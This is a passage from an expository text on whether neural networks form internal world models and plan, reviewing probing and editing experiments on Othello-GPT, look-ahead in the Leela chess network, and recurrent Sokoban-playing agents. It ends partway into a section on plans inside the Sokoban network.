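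In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games written as lists of squares. If Black opens at C5, the disc on D5 turns from white to black, but the list contains only "C5". The network received no board, colours or rules. Its input used an arbitrary label for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4.

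One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was then 0.02%.

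They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong in the network trained on random games, and about 26.2% wrong in a network with random weights. The comparison is needed because even an untrained network's activations keep some information about the moves. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

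To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, say a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read it as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *x* stands for the activations, *p(x)* for the board the probe reads from them, *B′* for the board the experimenters want, *L* for the mismatch between the two boards, and α for the step size. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also used unedited information from earlier ones and partly restored the old board. The experimenters therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onwards.

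Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted as mistakes both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the edited network made an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. If the edit had merely disrupted the network, it would have produced illegal moves rather than the right moves for a board it had never encountered. This is much stronger evidence that a representation guides behaviour than any of the place-cell recordings provide.

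### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues also tried simpler, linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations. These probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares and did little better than on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had been less accurate because of their labels. When they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99.6%, from about 75% with black and white labels.

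A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Write *m* = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Write *t* = 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If *c* = 1 means a black disc and −1 a white one, then

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't compute the colour from these two quantities even if the network represents both perfectly. A two-layer probe can compute the product. The nonlinear probe therefore succeeded partly because of its own computation, although the information about the board was in the network.

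The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The network made 0.10 mistakes on average after this edit, and 0.02 when they erased a disc instead. Some of the network's attention components alternated between the two players' moves, which is further evidence that it tracks players rather than colours.

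Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Because the rules are the same for both players, "mine" and "yours" are more useful for finding legal moves than "black" and "white", the obvious categories for someone looking at a board. A failed probe shows only that the information isn't readable under the labels and in the form the probe used. Place cell decoders are similarly limited because they can only return positions on a map the researcher supplied.

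### Retests on other networks

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

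Yuan and Søgaard asked whether different models had developed similar representations, instead of relying on board probes. They looked for a linear transformation that would align one model's activations with another's, and measured how closely the two then matched. When they found the transformation without using matched examples, the similarities ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. They also projected two models' activations back onto the board and found that the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it.

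They call this considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work, which seems overstated. Two models might have similar activations because both encode how far the game has progressed or which squares are usually filled by then. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, the models' top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so their similarity can't depend on an accurate board. The retest shows that many kinds of network can learn to make legal moves, but the editing experiments remain the best evidence that a network uses an internal board to do so.

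### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that the transformer Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game by updating the board after each move, as a person would, because each update would need its own layer and the model has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It must work out the board in some other way.

Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeat one of their examples in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's representation of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong. Since the network hardly ever predicts an illegal move, other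 rules must usually make up for such mistakes.

Singh and colleagues searched automatically for rules of this kind. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the position and the last move, to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still mostly predicted legal moves. When they removed the neurons instead, the network's performance dropped sharply.

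They also tested whether a neuron's effect was as specific as its rule. For each square, they chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off only the neurons that their trees linked to the first. For the 48 squares outside the central block, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions with the second. The tenfold difference supports the rules. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of positions with the first pattern, so the network must have other ways of computing that a move is legal. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, described by Maar (2025), which passes changes of ownership along from move to move and doesn't follow local rules.

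A network can use many small rules to work out the board and many others to find legal moves from it, so local rules are compatible with an internal board, though some critics treat them as an alternative to one. Singh and colleagues found that their trees worked about equally well with the board decoded from the network as with the true board. The local rules are still evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT has discovered a short, general procedure for the game.

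A finding by Nanda and colleagues is more of a problem for the idea of an internal board. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board can't be the source of those moves. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough. But editing the board in the second half of the game still changed the predicted moves as intended, with an average of 0.112 mistakes, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts that bypass it.

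### Two routes to the same corner

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has an accurate model of its environment. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A program with no information about the board, which gives all seven columns equal probability on every turn, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are almost never full.

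A stricter test uses the fact that any two histories leading to the same state allow the same legal continuations. The experimenters applied it to transformers trained on directions for trips between intersections in Manhattan, based on taxi data. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The experimenters chose an intersection and a destination, and found two different routes to that intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only steps to which it gave a probability above 1%. The network failed if any step in these continuations did not also have a probability above 1% after the second route.

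A companion test measured whether the network could distinguish different states. It used continuations legal in one state but not the other, and counted how many the network accepted only in the state where they were legal. Vafa and colleagues also ran both tests on Li's two Othello networks. In the table, the first two Othello figures in each row come from Li and colleagues' results.

| Network and training data | Top prediction legal | Current state read correctly by a probe | Same state treated alike | Different states distinguished |
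|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Manhattan, random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% of squares | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% of squares | 98% | 100% |

The first row shows that a probe can decode information from a network's activations that the network doesn't use to choose its output. The probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the network usually allowed different continuations after different routes to the same intersection. If the network had used a single map to choose turns, the route wouldn't have affected which continuations it allowed.

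Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so these flaws weren't the effect of a few errors on an otherwise good map.

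These faults affected performance when the experimenters forced detours. In Othello, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%.

The network trained on random games passes a test designed to expose incoherent models. This partly answers the critics, because it is the same network in which Nanda and colleagues found and edited the board. A network trained only to predict the next move can therefore learn to track a board consistently, although many networks that predict well don't.

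It is also unclear what the tests measure in the other networks. They count a move as predicted illegal if its probability is below 1%, but the move may be legal and one that an expert would never make. Earlier moves might also reveal a player's strength, which would be a good reason to make different predictions from the same board. Neither point explains the illegal moves after detours, which may have more to do with the amount of training, since the championship network learned from about 140,000 games and the other from 20 million. Yuan and Søgaard's GPT-2, trained from scratch, still predicted illegal moves 13.6% of the time after 200,000 random games. The Manhattan networks also learned from different amounts of data, 2.9 million shortest routes compared with 91 million random walks. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from using random data and how much from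 using more data.

### Using the board for something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello networks rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on small sets of labelled games. A network that relied on the board should then give the same label to two lists of moves that end in the same position. On scales where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards.

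The networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same legal moves. The experimenters also trained another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

In the same paper, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the equation that best described its predictions. They got a different, meaningless equation for each of five groups of solar systems. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

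The planet result shows that near-perfect predictions are poor evidence that a network has found the underlying laws. It doesn't show that the first network's predictions were guesswork. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without a theory of force, and this network's original task didn't require one either.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret. A transformer trained only on the new labels, with no earlier training on Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the one trained on Othello. It can't have started with a representation of the board, so the scores must partly reflect something else about how transformers learn. Vafa and colleagues did find that, among their trained networks, those with higher scores were also better at learning to answer real questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. But a network may contain information that further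 training fails to use. The test is therefore better evidence of how readily a network uses its representation of the board for new purposes than of whether it has one.

### Maps in memory and in mazes

Othello-GPT receives the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction, whereas an agent moving through a building has to remember what it has learned. In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to reach a given point in a house. The agents sensed only their own movement, but they still reached the goal about 95% of the time in houses they had never been in, partly by following walls.

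Wijmans and colleagues found that they could decode a map of the explored surroundings from an agent's memory. They then gave the memory from the end of a trip to a second agent, which had to make the same trip or return to the start. The second agent took shortcuts that the first hadn't taken, so the memory held more than a record of the turns that had led to the goal. The agents tended to lose information about exploratory detours and keep what was useful for the task, like the Othello networks that recovered only part of the board.

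This resembles a rat in a maze more closely than Othello does, but it isn't direct evidence of planning. An agent with a map could still choose each step using a learned rule based on its position, the nearby walls and the direction of the goal.

Transformers can also represent mazes. In 2023, Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes presented as lists of connected squares. A linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single position in the sequence, so the network had gathered the listed connections in one place. In 2024, Alex Spies and colleagues edited the representations of individual maze connections in such networks and found that this changed the paths they produced. Adding a connection worked more reliably than removing one. Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks receive every connection in their input, so the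 results show that they collect and use the connections, not that they infer a hidden maze.

### How far the boards and maps are decoupled

Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, which its input never contains. The colour of the disc on D5, for example, depends on a long series of moves, most of them on other squares. The representation therefore doesn't rely on a single cue, which makes it robust tracking in Sterelny's terms.

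The network's board representation is still cued in Gärdenfors's sense, because it stands for the present position and the moves in the input produce it. Experimenters can make the network represent a board that no game could reach, but there is no evidence that it does this on its own. The blind agents come somewhat closer to detachment, since they keep information about places they have left. But they gathered that information on the same trip, so it is still cued, like the memory of Gärdenfors's cat.

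These representations are free from particular responses only to a degree. A white disc at E6 can make some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board, so it doesn't trigger one fixed move. Li and colleagues found that the championship network's predicted move also depended on many squares that didn't affect whether it was legal, which suggests that the network also uses the board for strategy. But Sterelny's definition depends on what a state is for, and training has given the board state no use except predicting the next move. The 2025 experiments by Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks don't readily use the board for other purposes. The blind agents' maps are arguably more decoupled because they can support more than one trip, although the agents still use them only for navigation.

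None of these results shows offline planning. The represented board is a world model only in the weaker sense. Planning would also require a transition model, or at least a representation of some later position. According to some proofs, a sufficiently general agent must contain a transition model, but Othello-GPT only has to predict one move at a time. When it continues a game, each chosen move is added to the input, and the network works out the new board from the longer list. It can therefore produce a whole legal game without representing any move beyond the next one. To find out whether a network looks further ahead, researchers have to probe for future moves, as they have done with a chess-playing network.

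## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing network

Most strong chess programs choose moves by *search*, a form of decision-time planning. The program tries a move on an internal board, follows the possible replies for several more moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and compares the lines. A neural network can also play strong chess without a search program. It may have learned to recognise which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position, or it may be looking ahead within its own layers.

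### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish 16, a leading search program, had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the networks learned to predict those estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move in a separate pass and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through the opponent's replies. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain this score.

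The network was rated 2895, but only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. It also had a little help from search. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, Stockfish checked the prediction and, if it was confirmed, chose among those moves. Without that help, the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning and failed to finish the game.

The network's scores are cached values in the sense used earlier, except that they come from Stockfish's searches instead of the network's own rewards. "Amortized" in the paper's title means that the computation for planning is done in advance, during training. Such a network doesn't have to look ahead, but it could carry out some steps of a search in successive layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of equal size but different depth. Those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles,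 while those with 2 or 4 solved 55% or less. This result is consistent with internal search, but extra layers also help with many other computations.

Researchers have looked for internal look-ahead mainly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally combines a network with search. The network's *policy* output gives a probability for each legal move, and its *value* output estimates who will win. The search explores likely moves first, returns more often to those that lead to good positions, and plays the move it has explored most. Without search, Leela can play the policy's most probable move. A bot that did this reached ratings over 2600 on Lichess. Search still adds a great deal. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the policy network alone scored 2292 and the program with search scored 2858.

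### The network and the puzzles

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer with one position in its sequence for each of the 64 squares. It receives the current board as input, whereas Othello-GPT has to infer the board from a list of moves.

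The network scores a move using only its final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the *target square*. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve. Predicting those moves would have helped the network in training, because it was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

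Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the opponent makes the second move and the player makes the third. To find positions that call for look-ahead, they discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, since there is no obvious reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move didn't depend on an uncertain reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

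In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the checkmate two moves later. If Leela looks ahead, information about the future rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran Leela on the original puzzle, then on a slightly altered position in which the knight move was no longer good, and saved the activations from the second run. In a third run, they gave Leela the original puzzle again but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones. If the network then gave the knight move a much lower probability, the original activations for that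 square must have held information the network needed.

An obvious change to the position, such as adding a pawn that attacks g6, would also disturb much simpler computations. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of small changes for each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network, so that only a strong player would notice the difference between the two positions.

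In the example, the altered square was h6. At early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the input differed only there. At middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land on the third move. At late layers, it came from patching g6, the target of the knight move. The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in *log odds*. For a move with probability *p*,

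$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.15. A move with a probability of 50% would fall to 13%, and one with a probability of 90% would fall to 58%.

For comparison, the experimenters patched each square other than the third move's target, the altered square and the first move's target, and took the largest effect in each puzzle. The average reduction was only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it measures the third move's target against the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle.

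### From the third move back to the first

Patching shows that h4 holds important information, but not how that information reaches g6. It must travel by attention, which each layer of Leela divides among 24 *attention heads*. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of numbers that determine how much information every square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head and found that one in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other.

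In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest number in that head's table was the one that controls the flow of information from the third move's target square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set this one number to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this happens within a single pass over one position.

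Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found heads that connect squares the way a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They took puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, and blocked the flow of information out of that move's target square in the heads that matched the piece moving there. For a rook move, for example, they blocked only the rook heads and left open the link to the rook's starting square. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This result comes closest to planning, because it suggests that the network uses what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

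Researchers trained a probe to test whether the network's activations identify the third move. Given the first move's target square, the probe chose the square whose activations best matched it as the third move's target, then predicted which piece would move there. It was right 92% of the time on puzzles it hadn't been trained on. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network was right 15% of the time, so the probe's own training doesn't explain most of its accuracy.

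The probe shows that the future move can be decoded from the network's activations, and the interventions show that information on that move's target square affects the present choice. Together, these results meet the definition of look-ahead used here.

### The limits of the first experiments

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved and that were hard to solve without look-ahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and simpler rules may be enough in ordinary ones.

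The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually by capturing the piece there. All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. In those puzzles, zeroing the single number in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others, the opposite of the main result. Part of the look-ahead mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

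Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had little effect. This seems surprising, because a player who looks ahead has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this is because most replies in these puzzles are obvious, or because removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. The second explanation seems reasonable, since a sacrifice is no less attractive if the calculation leaves out the opponent's best answer.

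Search requires more than look-ahead, because a system must also generate several lines, judge where they lead and choose between them. Jenner and colleagues tested only the correct line in each puzzle and didn't show how the network arrived at it.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching that of the seventh move, the player's fourth, had a small effect. A probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, and Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

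L12H12 was most active when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. It responded to this pattern on moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and there were weaker signs that it did so on moves 5 to 7. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

These findings support both interpretations. A general look-ahead procedure would reuse one mechanism at different depths, and learning a separate rule for each depth would be wasteful. But a general procedure shouldn't depend so heavily on whether the opponent recaptures.

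Cruz also found that a probe could read the opponent's future moves quite accurately, even though patching the target squares of those moves had little effect. The network therefore represents at least some of these moves, and may use them in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal.

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it was undecided between two first moves, each followed by a clear reply and a clear third move. Only about 600 of more than 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. In these puzzles, patching the target square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. Information about where each line leads therefore seems to affect the choice between them.

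Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternative lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. If patching B's third move lowers B's score, the probability of A rises automatically. L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line separately. The simplest reading is that the network gathers support for several first moves in parallel and compares them only in the final step, when it converts scores into probabilities. That could count as a very shallow form of search, but these results don't show that information from one line affects which line the network examines next, as it does in Leela's external search.

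### How the choice changes from layer to layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela would play if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the resulting activations to the part of the network that produces the policy. This gave them a version of Leela for each layer, and they ran a tournament between these versions.

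| Where the move is read out | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The rating rises quickly at first, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then more than doubles by the end. The late rise begins at about the layer where L12H12 carries information from the third move to the first. This is consistent with look-ahead contributing to Leela's strength, but many other things change in the same layers. The early ratings may also understate what the network has already computed, because information stored on a future move's square can't affect the output until it reaches the square of a move that is legal now.

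Until the last few layers, the network's ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with its final ranking, so the network doesn't start with roughly the right answer and become more certain of it. In one puzzle with a mate in two, the preferred move was a queen move at the input, a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

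In other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the full network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner's team, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. The solution included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Many of the forgotten puzzles were mates in two.

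An intermediate layer might produce the correct move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the single number in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore present in many of these positions, even though the network's final move was wrong.

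They suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they estimated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations at layer 13 in that direction. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

The result supports their explanation, but removing an override may not account for all of the improvement. On a general set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making the network bolder should raise its score even where it hadn't already found the solution. The changed network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

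Sandmann and colleagues took the positions with forgotten solutions and ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move, so the training method doesn't explain the forgetting. The network had probably learned to play cautiously, which usually works, and carried this over to positions where it doesn't.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An explicit search that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have made the better choice. Internal look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's policy, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it even when checkmate is two moves away.

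### Recognition or calculation

The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes the conclusion of Jenner and colleagues that Leela looks ahead in a meaningful sense. Cruz, who extended their work, acknowledges that the new results can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

A sceptic could explain the knight sacrifice as a memorised pattern. Strong players know many standard combinations, including the sacrifice that draws a pawn away so that a rook can give mate. A network trained on enough games could store this combination as a pattern that includes all three moves. Recognising the pattern would activate information about h4 as well as g6, so a probe could read the rook move, and disturbing the information about h4 would make the pattern harder to recognise. The network would represent and use a future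 move, but it would have retrieved the move instead of working it out.

The altered positions rule out a crude version of this explanation. Each differs from its original by one small change that a weaker network hardly reacts to, yet Leela's preferred move changes. Stored patterns would have to be detailed enough to account for such changes in a great many positions. The piece-movement heads also fit the view that the network works out consequences from general knowledge of how pieces move. However, forgotten mates are easier to explain if the network has only recognised a promising pattern, since a system that had established a forced mate should not prefer a quiet move.

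Testing a network on unfamiliar positions is another way to separate recognition from calculation. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters, and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It also adapted to some extent to Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a random arrangement, but played it worse than programs that search explicitly. The network must therefore have learned something that transfers to new positions. But it could have chosen its moves by recombining many small patterns, as Othello-GPT seems to do with its local rules, without looking ahead.

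A stronger test would use the logic of Test 2 in the two-room example. Researchers could train a network on games that contain two tactics separately, removing every position in which the first leads into the second, and then give it puzzles that require both in sequence. If the network solved them, and patching the target square of the later move changed its first move, it would be hard to argue that the network had retrieved the whole line from memory.

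Even that would show only that the network looks ahead while choosing a single move. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so after the knight sacrifice and the pawn's capture it has to compute the rook move again from the new position. A network that carries activations from one step to the next could keep a plan and improve it, and researchers have looked for such plans in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

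## Planning inside a Sokoban-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single mistake can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner, for example, is stuck there because the player can't get behind it. Players therefore benefit from working out where all the boxes will go before moving any of them.

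Researchers have studied one kind of Sokoban-playing network in unusual detail, from its behaviour down to its individual weights. Unlike Leela's network, it carries activations over from one move to the next.

### A network that runs several times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Most later work examines a version that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each pass is called a *tick*.

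Each layer has 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board, so the network's internal state has the same layout as the level. The network updates a channel by applying the same small block of weights, a *kernel*, at every square. These kernels cover 3 × 3 squares, so most information travels no more than one square each time a layer runs.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The network received a reward for putting a box on a target and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for each step. Its design doesn't imitate a planning algorithm.

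### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, regardless of mechanism. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and play better when given more time.

After 20 million training steps, the DRC solved 80% of new levels, while no other network in the comparison solved more than 25%. After a billion steps, the DRC solved 99%, and a ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%. Of the networks designed to imitate planning, one that simulates future steps with a model solved 84%, and one built around a standard planning calculation solved 56%.

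The DRC also generalized to levels it had not trained on. Its performance fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes was raised from four to seven, whereas an earlier study had reported a 34% fall for the network that simulates future steps. When the DRC was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick.

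To test the effect of extra time, the experimenters made the player stand still at the start of a level. The network kept receiving the same picture of the board, and only its activations changed. Up to ten of these *thinking steps* raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations had no grid layout, didn't improve. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a rise of 4.7% with six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

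Extra thinking time is a useful behavioural test because the network receives no new information about the level while it waits, so any improvement must come from further computation. A network that read cached values off the board in a single pass would not improve. The extra time seems to have prevented premature moves. In levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

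### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes gains time by moving the player in a small loop, back to where it started, without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward, but the network had no action for standing still, so walking in a loop was its only way to delay.

The researchers collected 13,702 such loops, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Making the network take six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early loops. In another test, they made the network stand still whenever it was about to walk a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps. The loops therefore seem to have mattered mostly because they gave the network more time to compute.

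The experimenters also trained new networks that could stand still, and varied the penalty for doing so. The lower the penalty, the more often the networks delayed by standing still rather than walking, but the total number of steps spent on delays stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training favours the delay itself. Experimenters cannot vary the penalty for pausing at a junction over a rat's whole lifetime of learning.

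A network could still do all of this with clever rules, without ever representing a planned sequence of moves. Suppose it has learned not to push a box into a dead-end corridor. Information can cross the board in a straight line in about one move, but it may take longer to follow a winding corridor. The rule would then work better with more time, and a second rule against touching boxes until the activations settle would produce the loops. Because the network applies the same kernels at every square, such rules would also carry over to new levels and extra boxes.

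### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They don't require an explicit world model, because that would rule out a model-free agent from the start.

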